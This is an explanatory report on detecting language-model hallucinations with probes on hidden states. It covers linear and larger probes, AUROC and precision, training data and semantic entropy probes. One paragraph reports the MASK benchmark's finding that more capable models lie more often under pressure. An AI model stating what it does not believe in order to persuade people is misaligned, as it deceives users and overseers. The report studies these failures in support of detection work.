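# Detecting hallucinated answers and entities with probes on a language model's hidden states

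## What a hallucination probe is and how it is scored

A hallucination is fluent text written by a language model that is false or that the model's source document does not support. A hallucination probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes while writing to estimate whether the latest word, name or answer is wrong. Much of the interest in probes comes from how little computation they add. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe needs neither a second answer for comparison nor a web search.

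A hallucination probe can help catch invented details, such as fake citations, while a model is still writing. Given the prompt "collagen for knee arthritis evidence", Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, listed several studies and then their references, including "Kondo et al. (2017)" in the *Journal of Medicinal Food*, volume 20, issue 10, pages 1031 to 1038. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) includes the reply among its examples of confident hallucination. A probe running while the model wrote this reply would give each fragment of text a score between 0 and 1, perhaps 0.05 for the heading "References", 0.8 for "Kondo" and 0.7 for the page range. A program could use those scores to underline the reference before the model started the next one. The paper shows real scores for a legal answer, where the probe also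 flagged "at his residence in San Diego", a made-up detail that is neither a name nor a date.

Such references are common when a model works from memory. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references from nine openly available models and checked each field against a bibliographic database. When asked for fifteen references at once, no model got the author list right more than 14% of the time.

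### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The year "2002", for example, may be split into two tokens, the second of which is "02". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer adds to the vector the output of attention, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on the token's own vector. The resulting vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger Meta model, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, so a 500-token answer produces 40,000 hidden states.

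Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Kondo" depends only on the question and the answer up to and including "Kondo". This is why a probe can run while the model is still generating the answer. For the same reason, anyone with the model's weights can recover the same hidden states later by feeding the question and finished answer back through the model. Outsiders cannot do this if the developer keeps the weights private.

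### From a hidden state to a probability

Probes began as a tool for studying what a neural network represents inside. A researcher freezes the network, collects its hidden states for many labelled examples, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label. The standard form, which both Obeso and colleagues and CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, use, is linear:

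p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a number that shifts the result up or down. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total z = w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the hidden state had three dimensions instead of 8,192, with w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and b = −1.0. If the token "Kondo" has the hidden state (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), then w·h = 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.7. Adding b gives 1.7, and the sigmoid of 1.7 is about 0.85. A neighbouring token with the hidden state (0.5, 1.0, 0.5) gets 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.5, or a probability of about 0.38. Training sets only w and b, which for Llama-3.3-70B total 8,193 numbers, compared with the model's own 70 billion parameters.

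A probe's designer must choose which hidden state to read. Obeso and colleagues attach their probe 95% of the way through the model's layers (layer 76 of 80) and read every token. They give a whole name or date the score of its highest-scoring token, because the error may be in only part of it, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". For a short answer, one reading can be enough. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes a reading taken before the model begins its answer from one taken after the model has processed the answer. The earlier reading can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong, because there is no answer yet to judge.

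### False, unsupported, or a lie

The invented Kondo reference is an error about the world, because no document the user might have supplied would make it real. A claim can also be a hallucination because its source doesn't support it. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of how faithfully models summarise, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that says "water is odorless" is a hallucination, although it is true. CH-Wang and colleagues study this kind of failure and count additions as well as contradictions. In their sample text, a man buys a Nubian goat. If a summary adds that the Nubian is a British breed, they mark the addition as unsupported, although it is correct.

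Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, would reserve the word "hallucination" for text that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is later asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is out of date and false, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. This distinction is sensible if the aim is to find out why a model went wrong, but it is hard to apply because few people can search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in. Obeso and colleagues label names and dates by web search, and by that standard the Tokyo answer is an error.

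Hallucination is different from lying, which *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a statement that differs from what the model believes in order to get someone to accept it as true. The benchmark estimates a model's belief by asking neutrally, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). A model that lies has the right answer available, while a model that invents a reference usually does not, so there is no obvious reason a probe for one should detect the other. From here on, this report uses "hallucination" to mean false or unsupported text and does not cover deliberate deception.

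### What the scores measure

A probe's output becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold and flags every item above it as hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated items that are flagged, the false-positive rate is the share of correct items that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. Many studies report recall at a 10% false-positive rate.

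AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly drawn correct one. Say three hallucinated names score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The hallucinated name scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that scores every hallucinated item above every correct one has an AUROC of 1.0.

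A probe is calibrated if its scores match the actual error rates, so that about 80% of the items scored near 0.8 are wrong. AUROC does not measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score turns 0.8 into 0.64 but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Training often spoils calibration too. Chen and colleagues, for instance, balance their data so that half the references are wrong in the field being tested. That is a reasonable way to fit a classifier, but its raw scores will be too high on text where one reference in ten is wrong. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use a weaker standard called rank calibration, which requires only that higher uncertainty consistently goes with lower expected quality.

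For a user who sees the flags, precision is probably the figure that matters most, and it depends heavily on how common errors are. Take an answer with 100 names, dates and citations, 10 of them fabricated, and a detector with 72% recall at a 10% false-positive rate, which is what the best probe of Obeso and colleagues achieves on long answers. It flags about 7 of the 10 fabrications. It also flags 9 of the 90 correct items. Of the 16 or so flags, fewer than half are right. The same detector looks very different on other text:

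| Fabricated items per 100 | Fabrications flagged | Correct items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 9 | 44% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 9.8 | 13% |

If the detector separates correct items from hallucinated ones equally well in all three cases, its AUROC is the same in every row. AUROC compares one hallucinated item with one correct item at a time, so it is not affected when correct items outnumber hallucinated ones nine to one.

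Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained a small neural network on hidden states to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. Such tokens made up 2.4% of their test text. The network had an AUROC of 0.900, a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.39. These figures imply a false-positive rate of only about 2%, yet about two-thirds of the network's flags were wrong. Its precision was far better than the 2.4% expected from flagging at random, but much lower than a reader would expect from an AUROC of 0.900.

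*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses AUROC because it does not depend on the proportion of errors, so detectors can be compared across test sets with different proportions. That makes AUROC useful for comparing how well two methods rank items, but even then it can mislead about the part of the curve a system would use. On mathematics problems answered by Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues compared a plain linear probe with a LoRA probe, which also trains small added weights inside the model. The LoRA probe had a higher AUROC (0.875 against 0.864) but lower recall at 10% false positives (65% against 69%).

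Pooling tasks can also inflate AUROC. If one kind of task produces more hallucinations than another, a detector can raise its AUROC by scoring everything from that task higher. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.894 for a probe when all tasks are pooled, and 0.859 when each task is measured separately and the results are averaged. It also warns that the probe needs a new threshold when it is used on text with a different error rate.

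### What the test contains

Two probes can have the same AUROC on tests of very different difficulty. A short answer to a trivia question contains one fact and gets one label, while a long answer mixes true and false details, so the probe has to identify the false ones. Short-answer tests are often also made easier by how their questions are selected. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each trivia question and kept only the questions the model got right every time or wrong every time. This gives clean labels but removes the questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

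A probe's score also depends on how closely the test data resemble the training data. Studies normally hold back some examples for testing, but if these come from the same collection as the training examples, they share its subjects, format and style. A stricter test uses a different kind of material. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, built a classifier that uses only the text of a citation, not hidden states. It scored 0.876 on familiar data and 0.834 on citations from a language model absent from its training set. The drop can be much larger, and a single score for "citation hallucination" can hide it. The probes of Chen and colleagues scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the citation field they were trained for, such as author or year, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other fields, which is close to guessing.

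Finally, a probe's score can depend on who wrote the wrong answers. In a paired-example test, researchers feed the model ready-made correct and wrong answers and check whether the probe can tell them apart. These tests need no extra labeling and contain equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. But the wrong answers may differ from the right ones in wording, and a probe can then succeed by detecting that difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that on HaluEval, a popular benchmark of this type, a score computed only from the words of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. On two collections of answers that models had written freely, the same kind of score did no better than chance.

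Running finished text through a model is not a problem in itself. Agnimo and colleagues do this, but they give each model answers that it wrote itself and that human annotators then marked. The errors are therefore ones the model really makes. CH-Wang and colleagues used both errors from a model's own output and errors that people or software had planted by editing. Probes trained on the planted errors did poorly on the natural ones.

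## Training a probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones

An accuracy probe is a probe trained on answers or statements labelled correct or wrong. A model's own answers are the safest training data, because probes trained on planted errors do poorly on natural ones. In this section, "hallucination" means a false answer or statement, except where a test set supplies a source text.

### The recipe

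Training starts with thousands of questions with known answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* uses 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, for training, another 1,000 for choosing settings and 17,944 for testing. The model then answers each question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, have it write a free-form answer, taking the most probable token at each step. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, it might begin "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, also sample ten more answers to each trivia question with some randomness. Their training data can then include both right and wrong answers to the same question, so the probe can't score well just by recognising hard questions.

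Software then compares each answer with the reference, a step that is easy to get wrong. *PEP* accepts a TriviaQA answer if it contains the reference string. Suresh and colleagues accept an answer if it shares enough words with the reference, a rule that agreed with human labels 96% of the time. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this rule marked more than 95% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers wrong, and they excluded that pairing of model and dataset. The same model answered 74% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Suresh and colleagues attribute high error rates on Natural Questions to differences between its queries and a model's training text, but the rule could produce the same figure by rejecting correct answers that match the reference strings poorly.

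Studies also differ in how they label refusals. Orgad and colleagues leave them out, while Suresh and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination because they want to find correct answers. Counting refusals as hallucinations could train a probe to detect refusals instead of wrong answers. This probably did little harm on TriviaQA, where under 1% of the most-probable answers contained a refusal phrase.

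The researcher then runs each question and answer through the model and saves the hidden states. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state produces 2.6 million numbers for a 20-token answer. Most probes use only the 4,096 numbers from one token at one layer. To choose the token and layer, the researcher fits a separate probe for each candidate pair and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the questions set aside for choosing settings.

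Fitting a linear probe means finding the weights w and offset b that minimise a loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here N is the number of training answers, y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and p is the probe's output. If an answer is wrong, an output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and an output of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. The last term, the regularisation penalty, is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by λ, which the researcher sets. Fitting the probe with this penalty is called L2-regularised logistic regression.

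The penalty matters because hidden states are long. With 4,096 weights and 4,000 training answers, a linear probe can usually separate the two classes perfectly even if the labels are random. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, made the penalty a thousand times stronger than a common software default and raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 on three instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests). They also found that a more restricted method did better with 200 or fewer labelled examples, but regularised logistic regression had overtaken it by 500.

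Finally, the researcher tests the probe on held-out questions. If the data contain several answers to each question, all answers to the same question must go on the same side of the split, or the probe can memorise which questions the model tends to get wrong. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) measures this effect for ACT-ViT, a large probe discussed below, on answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Holding out whole questions, instead of splitting answers at random, lowered the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.828 on TyDiQA, a question-answering set, and from 0.876 to 0.854 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

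### Origins in true and false statements

The earliest well-known version of this method, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), used ready-made sentences to train the probe. Azaria and Mitchell introduced it in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, first posted in April 2023, which is about false statements rather than deception, despite its title. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For five of the topics, they worked from tables of facts and made false sentences by taking a value from another row, for example changing hydrogen's atomic number from 1 to 34.

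Azaria and Mitchell fed the sentences to two Meta models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and recorded the hidden state at the final token. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It had about 1.1 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the same hidden state. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each topic had been the test topic. This made it harder for the classifier to succeed by learning the patterns of one topic.

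On balanced data, where guessing gives about 50%, SAPLMA averaged 71% accuracy with OPT and 83% with Llama 2. Results for Llama 2 ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training text covers cities more fully. To check for memorisation, they retrained the network on shuffled true and false labels. With OPT, it fitted only 62.5% of the shuffled labels, compared with 86.4% of the real ones. Training was also limited to five passes over the data, which reduces memorisation.

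Length and word choice heavily affect the probability a model gives to a whole sentence, which makes that probability an unreliable alternative to a probe. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of a longer, true sentence that water is essential for humans. SAPLMA scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90, where 1 means true.

Results were weaker on text that OPT wrote. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 factual sentences and asked three people to check them on the web. The best SAPLMA classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%, because it labeled too many sentences true at the usual threshold of 0.5. Using 30% of the sentences to set the threshold raised it to about 0.88 on average and increased accuracy on the rest to 71%. A threshold chosen on template sentences therefore may not suit a model's own writing, even when the ranking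 is fairly good. *LUMOS* (2026), a work on tracing a model's knowledge to its training data, still uses SAPLMA, applying it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and picking the highest.

Other researchers soon found that SAPLMA's probes could fail on sentences containing "not". A probe might be detecting something that accompanies truth, such as a close association between "Paris" and "France", which stays just as strong in "Paris is not in France". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed data to separate truth from what accompanies it, using simple templates about city locations, Spanish translations and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or reversed versions. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

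Their simplest probe needs no iterative fitting. They average the hidden states of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe scores a new hidden state x, after subtracting the overall average, as sigmoid(θ·x), where θ points from the average hidden state for false statements to the average for true ones. Researchers often call such a vector a truth direction. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller classified more than 95% of the translation sentences correctly. Shared vocabulary can't easily explain this transfer between unrelated topics.

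Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were only detecting how likely the text was. They trained a probe on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. It did well on data where true sentences tended to be more likely than false ones, but worse than chance on some data where they tended to be less likely. In the negated translations, for example, truth and the 70B model's sentence probability had a correlation of −0.89.

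They then tested whether the direction affects what the model writes. They showed the 13B model a false translation, added the direction θ to certain hidden states, and measured how far the model moved towards labelling the sentence "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated the false sentence like a true one. With probes trained on city statements and their negations, the difference of averages scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, although the two classified the translations about equally well. A direction can therefore work well for detection even if the model mainly uses a different one.

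A direction learned from the likely and unlikely text, which had nothing to do with facts, still scored 0.70 in the same test. This may be because truth and sentence probability are closely correlated (0.95) in the translation data. Marks and Tegmark also chose uncontroversial statements that the models had very probably learned, so their results cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". They are even weaker evidence about obscure citations that the model never learned.

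### Which layer and which token to read

Azaria and Mitchell did not know which layer would work best. They reasoned that early layers probably handle basic features of the text and that the last layer mainly predicts the next token, so they tried five layers from the middle of the network to the end. In later work, the best layer is mostly in the middle or upper part. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probed every layer of three models with weights compressed to four bits each. The table compares some of those results with figures from the other two works.

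| Work | Model | Best layer | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Llama 2 7B | 16 of 32 | Ready-made statements |
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7B | 20 of 32 | Ready-made statements |
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7B | 28 of 32 | Its own sentences |
| Aiersilan | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 to 17 of 32 | Ready-made answers and claims |
| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5-7B | 19 to 20 of 28 | Ready-made answers and claims |
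| *PEP* | Qwen3-8B | 25 of 36 (median) | Its own answers |
| *PEP* | Qwen3-32B | 57 of 64 (median) | Its own answers |

The best layer seems to come later when a model processes text it generated itself, but only the OPT rows compare this with other text on the same model. Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for the shift. Choosing a poor layer lowers the score by a few points. When Lee and colleagues tested regularised logistic regression on ready-made answers, it averaged 0.918 on the last layer, 0.941 on the middle layer and 0.952 on the best layer.

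The choice of token can matter more. Many earlier probes read the last token of the answer, which may come long after the fact in question. Orgad and colleagues instead looked for the exact answer tokens, the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if someone altered them. In the sentence about Connecticut, these are the tokens of "Hartford". They fitted probes at each position for four models and ten datasets. The AUROC was fairly high at the end of the question, fell as the model began to write, peaked at the exact answer and rose again, less strongly, near the end. Here are some of their results for two instruction-tuned models:

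| Token the probe reads | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Probing the exact answer instead of the last token raises the probe's score by 0.02 to 0.18, but software must first find the exact answer. Orgad and colleagues prompt an instruction-tuned model to find it. This takes an extra language model call for each answer, which uses up some of the computation a probe is supposed to save.

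### Predicting an error before the answer exists

For Mistral on TriviaQA, the probe that read the end of the question beat the one that read the last token of the answer, although the first probe can only estimate how hard the question is for the model. That estimate is useful for deciding whether to search the web before answering, but not for choosing between several answers to one question, because they would all get the same score.

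A probe that reads the finished answer can also rely on question difficulty. Calculating AUROC only from pairs of answers to the same question shows how much this affects the score. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* reports this within-question AUROC for ACT-ViT with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.854 over all pairs and 0.785 within questions, so some of the overall score probably came from telling hard questions from easy ones. On TyDiQA, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.828 and 0.819.

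*PEP* aims to improve detection at either reading position by inserting a few extra vectors among the word vectors in the model's input, usually at the beginning. Training adjusts these vectors and a linear probe but not the model's own weights. With five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, that makes about 25,000 trainable numbers, including the probe. The inserted vectors act like an instruction to the model, and training tunes them to make errors as easy as possible to detect in the hidden states.

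With the finished answer available, *PEP* beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.856 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.755 to 0.868 for Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-32B, it also rose on grade-school maths problems (0.704 to 0.783) and medical exam questions (0.737 to 0.838). The exception was the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the medical questions, where both methods performed close to chance.

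More surprisingly, *PEP* did better with only the question than the ordinary linear probe did with the finished answer, again in eight of nine combinations. This suggests that much of the information that predicts whether these answers are correct is already present before the model writes the first word.

The gap may also mean that the linear probe was a weak baseline. *PEP* fitted it with the default penalty, the setting that Lee and colleagues improved on. On both TriviaQA and the maths problems, the linear probe's AUROC fell as the models grew and their hidden states got longer, which is consistent with overfitting. A stronger penalty might close part of the gap, but the gap is 0.11, several times what Lee and colleagues gained from theirs.

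*PEP* also takes more compute than a linear probe. Training took about 85 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on the maths problems, while a linear probe trains in seconds once the hidden states are saved. *PEP* needs an extra pass through the model because its inserted vectors change the hidden states that follow them, so it can't reuse the ones the model computed while answering. A single pass over existing text still takes much less compute than writing a new answer.

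### What a larger probe could add

SAPLMA used a neural network, and many later designs are more elaborate. Lee and colleagues asked in 2026 whether the extra machinery helps. They took three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets: TruthfulQA and two dialogue sets, one of which tests faithfulness to a source. All nine combinations were paired-example tests, in which the models read ready-made correct and wrong answers. These are the average scores:

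| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection on the difference between class averages | 0.834 |
| Classifier after removing that direction | 0.499 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| L2-regularised logistic regression, best layer | 0.952 |
| LayerMix (averages five layers) | 0.954 |

The first method is the difference of averages again, with the sign reversed. Lee and colleagues calculate δ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average hidden state of the hallucinated answers and μ₀ that of the correct ones. A new answer with hidden state h gets the score δ·h, which reduces the roughly 4,000 numbers in h to one. This score has an AUROC of 0.834, so the averages of the two classes differ clearly, but the classes still overlap considerably.

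For the second row, Lee and colleagues subtracted the component along δ from every hidden state. Detection fell to chance, and they conclude that the mean-shift direction is necessary. But this would happen with any data, because removing δ gives the two classes the same average in every direction. With equal averages, the single minimum of the logistic regression loss is at w = 0, so the best fit to the training data gives every answer the same score. The jump from 0.834 to 0.952 shows that the other directions are useful, and the fall to chance is not evidence against that.

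A made-up hidden state with two numbers shows how both results can hold. Let the first number be an error signal (1 for hallucinated answers, 0 for correct ones) plus a topic effect t that ranges from −3 to 3, and let the second number be t alone. On average the classes differ only in the first number, so δ = (1, 0), and projecting on δ gives the error signal plus t. Removing δ leaves only t, which carries no information about errors. But the weights (1, −1) subtract t from the first number and recover the error signal exactly.

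Linear discriminant analysis does this cancelling with the weights w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of entries in the hidden state varies together within a class. Σ is hard to estimate because, with 4,096 entries in the hidden state, it has about 8.4 million distinct values, while the TruthfulQA data contain only 4,135 answers. Shrinkage discriminant analysis makes the estimate more stable by blending it with a simpler matrix that has equal variances on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That brings the AUROC to 0.920, or 73% of the way from 0.834 to 0.952. Most of the gap therefore comes from correlated noise that a linear method can subtract. Lee and colleagues do not establish whether the remaining 0.032 reflects the shape of the data or a better kind of regularisation.

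All of these methods are linear, so comparing them can't show whether a curved boundary would separate correct answers from wrong ones better. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network with 256 hidden units on the same layer, and its AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations. They also ran SAPLMA's network, which reached 0.919, well below the regularised linear probe. In Aiersilan's tests on 12 combinations of model and dataset, a small network never beat a linear probe by more than 0.01. These tests are limited evidence because each dataset had at most 400 items, which left about 80 for testing and gave the larger classifier little to learn from. Three of the 12 combinations also used HaluEval's question-answering set, with a source text supplied. A score based only on the words can reach 0.98 on HaluEval, and both probes scored at least 0.997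 in these three combinations, so neither could beat the other by much.

Lee and colleagues propose LayerMix, which scores every layer by cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation). It then trains a regularised linear probe on each of the five best layers and averages the probes' outputs. LayerMix gains only 0.002 over the single best layer and 0.013 over always using the middle layer, but its practical benefit is that users don't have to know the best layer in advance. The whole procedure adds about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples. LayerMix also did better on larger models, with its AUROC on TruthfulQA rising from 0.867 for Qwen2-0.5B to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B.

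### Larger probes on text the model wrote

Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to paired examples, and their own small trial supports that limit. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a probe trained and tested on ready-made answers reached an AUROC of 0.943. When they used the mean-shift direction δ from those answers to score answers the model had written, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The directions for the two kinds of text were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.095. So δ has to be learned again from the model's own answers. The trial does not show whether a linear probe trained on those answers would be enough.

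The evidence for larger probes comes mainly from text that models wrote themselves. Suresh and colleagues designed cross-layer attention probing (CLAP), which reads the last token's hidden state at every layer, compresses each state to 128 numbers and passes them as a sequence through a small transformer. Attention lets CLAP weight the layers differently for each answer. They compared CLAP with a linear probe on the last layer, using five models and averaging over two trivia-style datasets and one reasoning dataset. On the models' most probable answers, CLAP's AUROC was higher by 0.1 to 2.5 points out of 100, depending on the model. On randomly sampled answers, the gain was 0.2 to 3.1 points when the training data also included sampled answers.

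The last layer is a weak baseline, however. When Suresh and colleagues tested on subjects outside the training data, the most accurate single layer was a stronger one. CLAP beat it on four models and lost to it on Llama-3.1-8B, with margins from −1.6% to 3.6%. Suresh and colleagues also tried a probe without attention, which compresses each layer, joins the results end to end and applies a linear classifier. On Llama-7B, it scored slightly higher than CLAP on the kind of data it was trained on (82.7 against 82.0 on TriviaQA), with half as many parameters. So reading all the layers may help, but there is little evidence that attention does. Lee and colleagues reran CLAP on their paired examples, where it averaged 0.928 against LayerMix's 0.954, though they note that CLAP was designed for a different setting.

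ACT-ViT uses hidden states from many layers and tokens at once. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) arrange these states in a grid of layers by tokens and process it with a network adapted from image recognition. *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out* (ffabffrasca) explains that a separate linear adapter for each language model first reduces its hidden states to a smaller size, so that one network can learn from several models together. An ordinary probe cannot do this because its weights fit only one model's hidden states. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that ACT-ViT consistently outperforms standard probes and benefits substantially from the joint training. Because ACT-ViT processes the whole grid, it does not need the exact answer token to be found first, which is a plausible source of its advantage on free text.

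Using more tokens can improve detection somewhat, but it takes more storage. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* tested ACT-ViT with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grids of 20 and 100 tokens. The larger grid took about five times the storage and raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.841 on TyDiQA, with whole questions held out, but only from 0.854 to 0.857 on TruthfulQA. LOTUS, a newer method from the same paper, beat ACT-ViT at both grid sizes.

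Liang and Wang present the most direct challenge to linear probes in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025). They found that neural networks were better than linear probes at detecting errors token by token in freely written text. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the task, which is a reasonable explanation. A probe that scores every token has to handle names, numbers and ordinary words in many positions, and one set of weights may not suit them all. With ready-made short answers, a probe reads only the final token of each example, and the data are far more uniform.

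For short answers, a regularised linear probe on a well-chosen layer and token is still the sensible probe to build first. If a more elaborate probe beats only a linear probe on the last layer, or one with weak regularisation, that result does not yet show that the extra parts are needed.

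## Probes that predict semantic entropy

Accuracy probes need labelled answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by training a probe to predict how much a model's answers to the same question disagree. A model that answers differently each time probably does not know the answer. In this section, "hallucination" means a false answer, except where a detector checks an answer against retrieved documents.

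### Measuring disagreement in meaning

The probe predicts semantic entropy, which *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses to detect confabulations. The paper defines these as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed can produce a different answer. In one of its examples, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

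To calculate semantic entropy, the model first answers the question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Software then groups the answers by meaning, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings of tokens but the same answer. A second language model judges whether one answer entails another, and two answers share a group only if each entails the other. The software takes the answers in turn, adding each to an existing group if it matches and starting a new group if it doesn't. Finally, it computes the entropy from each group's share of the answers:

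H = −Σ p log p, where p = (answers in the group) / (all answers)

Suppose that six of ten answers name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and one names a different protein, EGFR:

| Group | Answers | Share p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and log 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if six answers named KRAS G12D and three named KRAS G12C, the entropy would still be 0.90, although the most common answer would now be wrong.

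Kossen and colleagues describe a group's share in words as the fraction of answers in it, but their formula has a misprint and divides by the number of groups instead of the number of answers. In the example, that would give shares of 2, 1 and 1/3 and an entropy of −1.02, but entropy cannot be negative. *ShED-HD* (2025), a paper on lightweight detection, repeats the misprint. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives the correct formula, which uses each group's frequency among the sampled answers.

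A fuller version of semantic entropy weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Kossen and colleagues instead count the answers, because Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well and because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

The grouping step can wrongly separate compatible answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although a person would probably have accepted both.

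### Training on the model's own disagreement

Sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as writing one, and the software must also compare up to 45 pairs of answers. Kossen and colleagues pay this cost only while building the training set. For each question, they do the following:

1. The model writes one answer, taking the most probable token at each step, and they save its hidden states.
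2. The model writes ten more answers with randomness (a sampling temperature of 1), and they compute the semantic entropy of those ten.
3. They label the question "high" or "low" according to whether its entropy exceeds a threshold.
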